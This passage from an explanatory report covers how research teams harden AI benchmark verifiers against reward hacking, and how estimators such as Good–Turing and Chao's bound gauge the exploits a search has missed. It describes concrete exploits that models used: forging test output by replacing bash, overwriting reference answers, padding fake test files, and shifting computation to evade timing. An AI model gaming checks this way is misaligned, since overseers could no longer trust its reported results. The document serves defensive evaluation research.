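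A verifier can also reach zero successful attacks by rejecting everything. The last version in the table initially blocked every attack and every honest solution. Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax two of the verifier's checks. The relaxed version, whose results the table shows, still blocked every attack and accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's.

On Terminal-Bench, a blind search with shared repairs made some attacks more successful. Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of eight known exploits, such as replacing the program that runs the tests. These attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time before the repairs and 50.7% afterwards. The blind hacker had never used exploits of this kind, so the fixer had no reason to block them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs also added machinery for the exploits to use. When the repairs came from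 a search in which the hacker could read the source code, the success rate fell to 35.1%.

### Three curves from the same Terminal-Bench tasks

The October study is more detailed because it tested the verifiers at several points during the search. Zeng and colleagues ran their loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the hacker. They chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the results don't show how common exploits are in the whole benchmark. At each point, the stronger Claude Opus 5 made three new attempts on every task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

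| Version of the verifiers | Opus attacks blind; Luna searched blind | Opus attacks blind; Luna searched with the source | Opus attacks with the source; Luna searched with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Separate container, no repairs | 47.1% | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| After 2 iterations | 44.1% | 28.4% | 84.3% |
| After 5 iterations | 43.1% | 19.6% | 79.4% |
| After 10 iterations | 43.1% | 18.6% | 74.5% |
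| After 15 iterations | 45.1% | 17.6% | 71.6% |

These curves fall because they count the tasks another attacker can still hack after the repairs, while an ordinary discovery curve counts the exploits the search has found. Both kinds of curve flatten for the same reasons. When Luna searched without the source code, the number of tasks Opus could hack stayed between 44 and 46 from the second iteration on. When the same model could read the source code, it found enough exploits to bring the number down to 18, so the exploits it had missed weren't beyond its ability.

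The flat stretch may be partly because the search had already ended on many tasks. The blind search cost $56 in recorded model calls, and the search with source access cost $153. Those totals would make sense if the loop often stopped because Luna had failed three times in a row. The verifiers "after 15 iterations" would then be mostly the same as those after two, and the small changes between them, including the rise at the end, would come from luck in Opus's three attempts.

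The search with source access was still removing exploits between iterations 5 and 15, but blind attacks rarely revealed them, so the search also looks nearly finished if one considers only blind attacks. Over those ten iterations, the number of tasks that Opus could hack with the source code fell from 81 to 73, while the number it could hack blind fell from 20 to 18. At the end, Opus could still hack 71.6% of the tasks with the source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 61.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.8%.

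The per-trial rates are lower but lead to the same conclusion. After 15 iterations, 63.1% of Opus's individual attempts succeeded when it had the source code, down from 99.3% on the original verifiers. So the repairs made the attacks less reliable, even on tasks where one of the three attempts still worked.

### When blind attacks fall to zero

On KernelBench, the contrast between blind and verifier-aware attacks is even greater. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 tasks with GPT-5.6-Terra, another of the weaker models. Before the repairs, blind attacks by Sol worked on every task, those by Opus on 98.1% and those by Gemini on 88.7%. Afterwards, Sol and Opus succeeded on none, and Gemini on one task (1.9%). But with the source code, Sol could still hack 90.6% of the tasks, Opus 88.7% and Gemini 75.5%.

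Task 048 shows how a search can end with an exploit still open. The agent had to write a faster program for averaging the numbers in a large table. Terra's first attack overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and submitted zeros. After a repair, Terra read the saved answers and returned them. After another, it altered the code that produced those answers. It then returned correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when the verifier measured the time. When the fixer made the verifier check the timed results too, Terra calculated the answer once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input.

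The fifth repair gave each timed run a new input. Terra's next three attacks failed, and the search ended with the task labelled robust. Opus then found another exploit, which did the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work. The verifier measured only GPU time. All five repairs had passed their checks, and the discovery curve had gone flat because Terra had not found this exploit in three attempts.

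Whether an exploit like this matters depends on what future agents will know. Zhong and colleagues consider blind attacks the realistic threat, because an agent in training or evaluation normally sees the task but not the verifier's code. If that remains true, the fall to zero on KernelBench is a substantial improvement. But Zeng and colleagues plan to publish their hardened verifiers, and later models could learn about these verifiers from training data.

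### Zero finds in a fixed pool of attacks

A flat discovery curve is easiest to interpret when the search has a known limit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, the June 2026 study that applied fuzzing to verifiers, used simple verifiers with deliberate bugs, along with stricter versions of each. One verifier checked answers to arithmetic problems, and another checked tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. The searcher picked answers from a fixed pool of templates and received no feedback except whether each one earned the reward.

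The searcher ran 100 independent trials against each type of verifier. It found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of the arithmetic trials and 98 of the tool-call trials, and within four attempts in all of them. Against the strict verifiers, it found none in 100 trials, however many attempts it had. More attempts with the same pool would add little, because the templates limit what the searcher can try. The paper similarly notes that its strict verifiers' error rate of zero applies only to the answers it generated.

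Some of the study's other zero results are even less informative. In its training simulations, an answer counted as wrong only if the strict verifier rejected it, so that verifier's exploit rate was zero by definition. The study also tested jsonschema, an existing program for checking structured data, on 80 faulty tool calls. It accepted none, but only because it couldn't read any of them in the format provided. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of good checking and recommends reporting how many inputs a verifier could process.

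A search can also have a high discovery rate without finding many different flaws. The study's adaptive fuzzer kept the answers that the buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected, then made variations of them. After one round, every new answer was an apparent exploit, compared with 51% to 89% before. This shows that the bugs were easy to exploit repeatedly, but a tester who counted each variation as a new flaw would see a steep discovery curve produced by a handful of bugs.

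The repairs to the arithmetic verifier show that progress can resume even after a real pause. The original verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number it found. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but a stricter comparison of the numbers then reduced it to zero.

### Attacking benchmarks again after a patch

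Benchmark developers often test a patch by rerunning the old exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* compares this test with a new search for exploits. After BenchJack had hacked ten benchmarks, a coding agent patched them, and the original exploits then failed on nearly every task. BenchJack then audited the patched versions for new exploits. On six of the ten benchmarks, it could still hack more than two thirds of the tasks.

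| Benchmark | Tasks hacked after the patch | How the new exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | The agent wrote the reward file in advance |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | Row numbers let the agent look up the answers in public data |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) | The agent replaced the program that starts the tests |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | Fake test programs were too large for the clean-up to delete |
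| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) | Code in an ordinary project file ran when the tests loaded it |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | The agent changed a library function that the verifier used |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) | A test settings file in a subfolder escaped the clean-up |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 (15%) | Some checks still ran in the agent's own workspace |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) | The agent waited briefly and then declared the task impossible |
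| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) | One answer listed every number from 0 to 999 |

Many of the new exploits were small changes to the old ones. The SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious programs smaller than 4 kilobytes, so BenchJack added about 5 kilobytes of comments to its fake programs. The Terminal-Bench patch surrounded the real test output with secret random codes to prevent forgery. BenchJack replaced bash, which ran the tests, with a version that printed false results between the genuine codes. Both patches blocked one form of the exploit without fixing the underlying weakness.

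The paper then continued the cycle of patches and attacks for three rounds on the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked best. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round, ending below 10% on all four benchmarks and at zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The results on those two are the study's clearest evidence that exploits can run out, because BenchJack had found new exploits on both after the first patch but found none at the end.

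However, both zeros come from BenchJack's own attacks. BenchJack and the patching agent both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so they may share some blind spots. On KernelBench task 048, Opus found another exploit after Terra's search had ended, so a different model might also find exploits that BenchJack missed. The zeros on OSWorld and WebArena would be more convincing if an attack by a different model also failed.

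### Why the searches still made the environments safer

The repairs made hacking less common, although some exploits remained. Zeng and colleagues tested three benchmarks with three outside models and three kinds of attack: blind, with descriptions of known exploits, and with the source code. The share of hackable tasks fell in all 27 combinations. Across the three benchmarks, Opus could hack 295 tasks blind before the repairs, and afterwards it failed on 201 of them in all three attempts. Honest solutions mostly still passed, although the share of Gemini's attempts that succeeded on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

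Separating the verifier from the agent's workspace produced some of the largest improvements because it blocked entire classes of exploits, including altered interpreters like the one in the sorting task. On Terminal-Bench, separation alone reduced the share of tasks that Sol could hack with descriptions of known exploits from 99.0% to 4.9%. But after separation, Sol could still hack 31.4% of tasks without the descriptions, which had been directing it to exploits that no longer worked. A low success rate for known exploits is therefore poor evidence about unknown ones.

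When Zeng and colleagues ran the whole loop without separating the verifier from the agent, known exploits still worked on 94.1% of the tasks for Opus after fifteen iterations of repairs, compared with 6.9% when they included the separation. BenchJack similarly found that the best predictor of whether a patch would hold was whether the agent's own process, user account or container produced the data that the verifier read.

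Separation still leaves flaws in the checks. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, it reduced Opus's success rate with the source code only from 100% to 99.0%. The search and its repairs then reduced the rate to 71.6%. Some flaws can't be repaired in the verifier. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no check there can verify that the agent overwrote the file first.

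In other cases, the search seems to have stopped at the right time. In SETA task 1301, the agent had to repair a program that shuts down other programs safely. Luna first earned the reward by writing false messages to a log, and then by altering or imitating the programs that were supposed to shut down. After four repairs to the task, Luna's next three attacks failed and the search ended. Opus, with access to the source code, had succeeded in all three attempts on the original version but failed in all three on the repaired one. Three attempts can easily miss an exploit, but this outside test was at least consistent with the decision to stop.

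Zhong and colleagues give a reason to expect such agreement in some settings. If the hacker and the later agent come from the same generation of models and have similar training, they will tend to find the same exploits. A flat curve would then be a fair guide to what that agent could do, even if many other exploits remained. Their KernelBench results fit this idea to some extent. The repairs from Gemini 3 Flash's blind search reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 76% to 20% but left Claude Opus 4.7's at 61%. This is weak evidence because it covers only two outside models, but it supports using a model from another developer for the final attack.

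## Statistical estimators of what a search has missed

The counts behind a discovery curve contain more information than its shape because they include how often the search found each item. A search that has found most items only once has probably missed many others, while one that has found every item twenty times has probably missed few similar ones. Statisticians have developed formulas based on this idea, and researchers have been testing them on fuzzers since 2018.

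### Testing as a survey of species

Most of the formulas come from ecology. Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rain forest, so they usually catch a sample, sort it into species, and use the rarest species to estimate how much the sample is missing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that fuzzing works in much the same way. A program's possible inputs are like the insects in the forest, and the inputs tested are like the sample. An input's species is whatever the tester's tools record about it, such as the path it takes through the code or the memory error it causes.

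Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample predict the missing ones. A path that the fuzzer takes once a second reveals little about the paths it has never taken. Those are probably at least as hard to reach as a path it took once in a week, so the rare path is a better guide to them.

Ecologists estimate both the probability that the next specimen belongs to a new species and the number of species they have not seen. The probability can be low even when the number is large. If a search has missed 10,000 items, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up per attempt, the next attempt has only about a one-in-100,000 chance of finding any of them.

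### Good–Turing: the chance that the next attempt is new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the standard estimate of this chance, the discovery probability, while working on German naval codes in the Second World War. The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of attempts and f₁ is the number of singletons, the items seen exactly once.

To see why this works, suppose that each attempt shows one item, that the attempts are independent, and that item i always has the same probability pᵢ. The chance that n attempts all miss item i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The next attempt is a discovery if it shows an item that the first n missed, so the expected discovery probability is a sum over all items:

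Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because the probabilities are unknown. However, the expected number of singletons is almost the same sum. Item i is a singleton if one attempt shows it and the other n − 1 miss it. Any of the n attempts could be the one that shows it, so the probability is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all items and dividing by n gives:

expected f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

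On average, the estimate equals the expected discovery probability after n − 1 attempts, so it is slightly too high for n attempts, but by no more than 1/n.

The estimate f₁/n can also be explained without algebra. If any given attempt had come after all the others, it would have been a discovery if and only if its item is a singleton. The share of attempts for which this is true is f₁/n.

Suppose a searcher makes 20 attempts and sees seven different items:

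| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are three singletons (E, F and G), so the estimated chance that the next attempt shows something new is 3/20, or 15%.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate in a simulation of Turing's problem. The simulation draws 2,000 keys from 17,576 three-letter combinations, some much likelier than others. The draws include 1,009 different keys, 802 of which appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next draw is new is 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In 1,000 further draws, 41.2% were new, a difference well within what chance would produce. The first 2,000 draws had missed 94% of the possible keys, yet more than half of the further draws were repeats, because the missing keys were mostly unlikely ones.

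### Chao's bound: how many items remain

The discovery probability doesn't determine how many items are missing. In the example with 20 attempts, the missing 15% could in principle belong to one item, although 20 attempts would be unlikely to miss it. It could also belong to 1,500 items with a 0.01% chance each, or to a million rarer ones. The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed, in 1984, to estimate only a lower bound on the number of unseen items, f₀:

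f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of doubletons, the items seen exactly twice. The example has two doubletons (C and D), so the bound is 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25. The searcher has seen seven items, so the estimated total is at least 9.25.

The bound follows from the same probabilities as before. The expected values of the three counts are:

- f₀: Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ
- f₁: n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹
- f₂: ½n(n − 1) Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

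Each term in the sum for f₁ is the square root of the matching terms for f₀ and f₂ multiplied together. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any lists of numbers, then says that the square of the sum for f₁ can't exceed the other two sums multiplied together. Rearranging gives:

expected f₀ ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × (expected f₁)²/(2 × expected f₂)

For large n the first factor is almost 1. The two sides are equal only when all items are equally likely. If some items are much rarer than others, the true number can be far higher. No number of attempts gives an upper limit without further assumptions, because there could always be more items that are even rarer.

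The version for repeated runs has the same form. For each of t runs, the tester records which items appeared, and f₁ and f₂ become the numbers of items that appeared in exactly one run and in exactly two. The bound is ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂), or ((t − 1)/t) × f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 if f₂ = 0. If four items appeared in exactly one of five runs and two items appeared in exactly two, the bound is 0.8 × 16/4 = 3.2 unseen items.

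This version allows attempts within a run to influence each other, as long as the runs are independent. Fuzzing studies often violate that condition because they treat successive 15-minute stretches of a single campaign as separate runs, and what happens in one stretch affects the next.

Both formulas use few observations, but Chao's is more sensitive. If the searcher in the example makes one more attempt and sees item D a third time, only one doubleton is left and the bound doubles to 4.5. The Good–Turing estimate falls only slightly, from 15% to 14.3%.

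### How little 1,000 attempts guarantee

The Good–Turing estimate is nearly right on average, but a tester has only one search and needs to know how far off it could be. A published bound answers this for independent attempts, whatever the probabilities of the items. With confidence 1 − γ, the true discovery probability differs from f₁/n by at most:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 1,000 attempts and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this is 0.001 + 0.160, or about 0.16. If a search of 1,000 attempts ends with no singletons, the estimate is zero, but under the guarantee the chance that the next attempt shows something new could still be as high as about 16%.

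Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. A margin of one percentage point takes about 257,000 attempts. A fuzzer can make that many in a few minutes, but a searcher that needs minutes for each attempt can't. Even for fuzzers the guarantee is seldom useful, because the probabilities to be estimated are often below 0.0001, and a margin of 0.0001 takes about 2.6 billion attempts. The actual error is usually much smaller than the guaranteed margin, so the argument for using the estimate relies mainly on experiments.

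### From new code to new bugs

Fuzzing researchers are usually less interested in new code than in residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far. They can't count singletons among bugs they have never seen, so they place the risk below two quantities that they can estimate:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input covers any new code. The coverage rate is the expected number of new code elements, such as lines or branches, that the next input covers.

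The discovery probability can't exceed the coverage rate, because an input that covers something new covers at least one new element. The coverage rate can be much larger, though. If one input in 100 enters a new part of the program and covers 30 new lines there, the discovery probability is 1% and the coverage rate is 0.3 new lines per input. When an input can cover many elements, the sum in the Good–Turing derivation becomes the coverage rate, so f₁/n estimates the coverage rate rather than the discovery probability.

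Residual risk is at most the discovery probability only if an input that reveals the first bug also counts as revealing something new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) ensures this by including bugs among the items an input can reveal. But its estimates use only counts of code elements, since no bug has appeared yet. A bug in code that has already run many times adds to the risk without changing those counts.

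The zero-filled output in the sorting task is such a case. It runs the same statements as a correct answer, so once tests have covered the whole verifier, the chance of covering new code is zero. If a searcher submits zeros on one attempt in ten, its chance of earning the reward this way is still 10%, and the chain would require 10% to be at most zero. A check that recognised wrong lists would restore the inequality, because the tester could then count an accepted wrong list as an item of its own. Böhme's 2018 paper accordingly limits its guarantee to vulnerabilities that the tester's tools can detect. Even with the extra check, singletons among lines of code would provide no information about the zeros.

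If attempts are independent and testers can reliably recognise bugs, they can bound the residual risk more simply, without coverage data. When 1,000 attempts reveal no bug, the residual risk is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a higher risk would have produced at least one bug more than 95% of the time. This bound is often lower than the estimated discovery probability, so the argument for using code coverage is stronger when the chance of finding a bug changes during the search.

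### Adaptive bias

In most modern fuzzing, the chance of making a particular discovery changes during the search. A blackbox fuzzer doesn't use the results of earlier inputs, so its attempts can be independent draws. A greybox fuzzer such as AFL saves inputs that reach new code and alters them to make later inputs, so each saved input changes the probabilities of everything the fuzzer might find next. The resulting error in formulas that assume fixed probabilities is called adaptive bias.

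Suppose one input in 1,000 gets past a program's first check, and one in 1,000 of those reveals a bug. A blackbox fuzzer has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the bug on each attempt. A greybox fuzzer saves the first input that passes the check. If it then bases half its attempts on that input, and one in 1,000 of the altered copies reveals the bug, its chance rises to one in 2,000. A correct estimate of its chance from before it saved the input would now be 500 times too low.

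*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, compares a greybox and a blackbox fuzzer after the same number of inputs. It defines adaptive bias as the number of new elements the greybox fuzzer finds with its next input, minus the number the blackbox fuzzer finds with its own. This difference is easy to measure but can mislead late in a campaign, when the greybox fuzzer may find less with each input because it has already found more.

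Böhme's 2018 study ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and reported reasonably low bias in the estimates, which shrank as the campaigns went on, although it called the results preliminary. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. The paper proposes new estimators to correct for this.

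### When one input brings a thousand singletons

Lee and Böhme tested the original formula and the corrected ones, and found both overestimates and underestimates. They began with blackbox fuzzing, where adaptive bias can't cause the errors, and there the Good–Turing estimate was usually too high.

The reason is that a single input can reach many new code elements at once. In Lee and Böhme's invented example, a program has a long section that inputs rarely enter. After 99 inputs there are four singletons, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input enters the long section, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21. That value is impossible as a probability, and even as a coverage rate it is a very large jump for one input to cause.

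Their remedy is to divide the number of inputs that contain at least one singleton by n. In the example, three inputs do, so the estimate is 3/100. Taking one attempt out of the pile justifies this estimate too, because an input would have been new exactly when it contains something that no other input does.

Lee and Böhme compared the two methods on eight programs, with 20 campaigns of 24 hours each. To find the true discovery probability, they ran the fuzzer for the same number of inputs again and counted how many covered something new. The original estimate's average error was between 0.7 and 16 times the true value, depending on the program. The new method's average error was between 0.1 and 4.7 times the true value, and it was smaller on all eight programs.

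One run on the font library FreeType shows the difference. After 24 hours there were 425 singletons, but they came from only 59 inputs, and 58 inputs in the next batch of the same size covered something new. On the image library libpng the methods were equally good, because the six remaining singletons came from six different inputs. Three inputs in the next batch covered something new.

Such errors affect when a tester stops. On the SQLite database, the true discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes, and the original estimate reached it after almost six hours.

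Neither method came close to the actual chance of finding a bug. On four programs with known crashes, with five campaigns each, the average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk for the original estimate and between 39 and 348 times for the new one. Both erred on the safe side by overestimating, since the estimate is meant as an upper bound, but a tester who waited for it to fall to a target would continue long after the true risk had reached that target.

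In greybox fuzzing, the two corrected estimators from 2021 erred in opposite directions. The Reset estimator, which uses only singletons from the period since the fuzzer last saved a new input, underestimated the discovery probability by at least a factor of 100 on all eight programs and by a factor of about 2,600 on average (geometric mean). The formula, as Lee and Böhme print it, divides this recent count by all inputs since the start of the campaign, which would by itself lower the estimate.

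The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighting each estimate by how often the fuzzer uses that input. It overestimated the probability by a factor of about 70 on average, partly because it gives a high default value to saved inputs that the fuzzer hasn't yet used. Counting inputs instead of singletons reduced the factor only to about 33.

### Predicting the rest of a campaign

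A tester deciding whether to continue also needs to know how quickly the coverage rate will fall. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard prediction method from ecology on five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each. The method underestimated new coverage on four of the five.

They then tried to remove the adaptive bias by taking short stretches of the campaign, in which the fuzzer's behavior changes less, and shuffling the order of the observations in each. This turns each stretch into something like a blackbox campaign with fixed probabilities. The method estimates the coverage rate from many such stretches, fits a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extends the line into the future.

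For predictions half as far ahead as the campaign had already run, the average error for each program ranged from 0.07 to 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.2 to 2.9 for the standard method. The paper's comparisons in orders of magnitude suggest that the logarithms are base 10. If so, the largest average error is a factor of about 8, compared with about 800 for the standard method.

The improvement was smaller on the practical question of when the rate would fall below a chosen threshold. The new method was significantly better on three programs. On FreeType, the actual rate at the predicted time was typically still 1.7 times the threshold, compared with 2.5 times for the standard method. On the other two programs, the difference was not significant.

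Many of these campaigns also ran out of singletons, at which point both methods would have predicted no further discoveries. The researchers therefore added one to every count. They note that the standard method would have underestimated by more without this adjustment.

### Estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach

Estimates of the total number of reachable elements have their own problems. In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues tested seven formulas for estimating this total, including Chao's. They first used five small programs with 63 to 228 basic blocks (stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching). A fuzzer covers everything it can reach in these programs within a million inputs, so the true total is known. They repeated each campaign more than 990 times.

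Early in the campaigns, all seven formulas underestimated the total. Later, as coverage neared its limit, they overestimated it, by up to 15% on average for six of the seven, and then converged on the true value. The two Jackknife formulas were the most accurate. The simpler one adds the number of singletons to the number of items already seen.

The same study ran 30 week-long greybox campaigns on each of six real programs. The programs' true coverage limits are unknown, but they are at least as high as the coverage reached after a week. The table compares that coverage with the highest of the seven estimates after one day. Figures are average numbers of basic blocks.

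| Program | Covered after a day | Highest estimate after a day | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer went on to cover more code than the highest estimate of what it could reach. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven formulas indicated that the search was complete after a day. The formulas all use the same few counts of rare items, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

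Adaptive bias doesn't fully explain these underestimates. The researchers also created artificial campaigns by drawing blocks independently, with the frequencies observed during the real week. This removed the adaptive bias and kept the number of blocks fixed. Until a campaign was within about a factor of ten of the length needed to cover every block, the counts contained almost no information about the rarest blocks and the estimates were still too low. After that, the estimates were accurate to within 3%.

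Real campaigns seldom seem to get that far. The study also examined week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, and coverage showed no sign of approaching a limit for 31 of the programs. For most of those 31, each tenfold increase in time added roughly the same amount of new coverage.

### Why some estimates are too high and others too low

Published summaries of this research can sound contradictory. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, write that existing estimators often put reachable coverage too high. Their paper on coverage feedback from the same year, with most of the same authors, describes a systematic tendency to put it too low. The experiments suggest that both can happen, depending on the quantity and the stage of the search:

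| Quantity | Conditions | Usual error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of new code (f₁/n) | Blackbox fuzzing | Too high | One input can bring many singletons |
| Chance of new code (f₁/n) | Greybox fuzzing | Too low | Saved inputs make discoveries more likely |
| Chance of a bug, judged by new code | Blackbox fuzzing, detectable bugs | Far too high | Most new code has no bug |
| Number of reachable elements | Large program, far from its limit | Too low | Many elements are too rare to have appeared |
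| Number of reachable elements | Small program, close to its limit | Slightly too high | A few late singletons have a large effect |

This division has exceptions. In the artificial campaigns from 2023, Chao's formula and some others gave totals that were much too high after the first few thousand inputs and too low later. Chao's lower bound applies to expected counts, so the estimate from an unlucky sample with few doubletons can exceed the true number.

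Describing the probabilities better does not necessarily reduce these errors. Attanayake and colleagues fitted six families of distributions to coverage data from seven programs. The Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, which has a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, fitted the data best by every measure they used, but its estimates of reachable coverage were no more accurate than those of formulas that assume no particular distribution. This can happen because two distributions can fit the observed elements equally well and still imply very different numbers of unobserved elements.

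### Tests with known answers

Estimators of how much code is reachable are hard to test on large programs because the true number is unknown. It is known for small programs, but those may not resemble large ones. In 2025, Liyanage and colleagues proposed generating 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each from formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building sentences in a language. The rules also determine each program's structure, so the researchers know which parts are reachable. They planned to fuzz each program 100 times for at least 24 hours and check whether the true number of reachable parts falls within the 90% confidence interval of each of 12 estimators.

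Their second test does not require a known answer. They would apply the estimators to 32 real programs, first with short sampling units, such as 15 minutes, and then with longer ones. An element that appears at 10:05 and 10:20 is a doubleton when the units last 15 minutes and a singleton when they last an hour. A reliable estimator should give about the same total either way. Liyanage and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the units altered estimates of how many mutants tests could detect. Their paper gives no error rates because it is a registered report, which sets out an experiment before the results exist.

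The 2026 paper on coverage feedback is also a registered report. It would test a proposed rule that the estimates can be trusted once the number of singletons has fallen to the number of doubletons. The hypothesis is that coverage feedback no longer helps the fuzzer much by then, so adaptive bias is small, and that from then on there are at least as many singletons as unseen elements. Attanayake and colleagues would run the same fuzzer with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two sets of estimates agree at that point. They would also use generated programs with known answers.

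The rule works when all elements are equally likely. If there are S elements and the fuzzer has covered each one λ times on average, about Se^(−λ) are unseen, λSe^(−λ) are singletons, and (λ²/2)Se^(−λ) are doubletons. Singletons and doubletons are equal when λ = 2, and there are then half as many unseen elements as singletons.

This method can fail badly when some elements are much rarer than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 common elements and 1,000 that are a thousand times less likely. When singletons and doubletons are equal, there are about 270 of each, and about 1,130 elements are still unseen. Attanayake and colleagues accept that such programs can exist but expect them to be uncommon. The 2023 results for gif2png cast some doubt on that expectation. After a day, the simpler Jackknife estimate rounded to the current coverage, so almost no singletons were left, but the fuzzer still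 covered another 20 blocks by the end of the week.

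## Applying the estimators to exploit searches

Researchers have mostly tested these estimators on fuzzers, which can make millions of attempts. A language model that searches for exploits may make only a few hundred, or go through a set of tasks three times. The formulas also work on small samples if someone records how often each item turned up. One published audit gives enough detail to try them.

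### Three runs over 49 tasks

The audit is Rajan's search of 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The stronger of its two attackers was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each task, the attacker was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, was told that the exploit must not be this fix, and could propose up to three patches. Rajan ran the whole search three times and found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Across the three runs, 35 different tasks were found hackable, 29 of them in at least two runs.

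We can work out how often each task appeared from these numbers. Six tasks appeared in only one run. There were 85 finds across the three runs, so the other 29 tasks account for 79. Two finds for each of those tasks make 58, and the remaining 21 must be third finds. So 21 tasks appeared in all three runs, and eight appeared in two.

| Runs in which the task was hackable | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21 |
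| 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 14 |

The following calculation is this report's own and does not come from Rajan's paper. With three runs, six singletons and eight doubletons, Chao's formula for repeated runs gives:

(2/3) × 6²/(2 × 8) = 1.5 unseen tasks

The estimated total is therefore 36.5, and the three runs seem to have found about 96% of the tasks that this attacker can hack. A single run found about 77% of them, which supports Rajan's advice to repeat such audits.

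The same counts also give a testable prediction about a fourth run. Each of the three runs found, on average, two tasks that the other two missed (six singletons in total), so a fourth run should add about two new tasks, or slightly fewer.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If two of the doubletons had appeared in only one run, there would be eight singletons and six doubletons, and the estimate of unseen tasks would rise from 1.5 to 3.6. The number of unseen tasks can't exceed 14, because there are only 49 tasks.

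### One attacker and one prompt

Before using Sonnet 5.5, Rajan had run the same search once with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found 11 hackable tasks. Suppose three runs with Sonnet 4 had each found the same 11 tasks. There would be no singletons, so Chao's formula would estimate a total of 11. The search would look complete, although Sonnet 5.5 could hack at least 35 tasks with the same tests.

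The formula estimates how many tasks would eventually turn up if the same search were repeated indefinitely, so this would not be an error in the formula. A task that Sonnet 4 can never hack has zero probability of turning up in that search, so it never appears in the counts. The total of 36.5 has the same limitation, and a stronger model could raise it just as Sonnet 5.5 did.

The number of hackable tasks found also depends on the prompt. When Rajan removed the lines of the gold patch from it, Sonnet 5.5 found 14, 18 and 15 hackable tasks, about half as many as before. An agent in training wouldn't see the gold patch, so these lower numbers may be closer to what it would find at first. A designer who wants to know what a well-informed attacker can do would prefer the higher numbers from the original prompt.

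Some evidence suggests that the tests for the tasks Sonnet 5.5 hacked also help other models pass. In the 134 public submissions to the benchmark that Rajan examined, models passed the tasks Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because any patch, right or wrong, is more likely to be accepted on those tasks. After allowing for that, the tasks hacked in at least two runs still had unusually high pass rates (p = 0.014). Rajan calls the effect real but modest. This result doesn't show that the other models used the same exploits.

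### Counting tasks hides the routes

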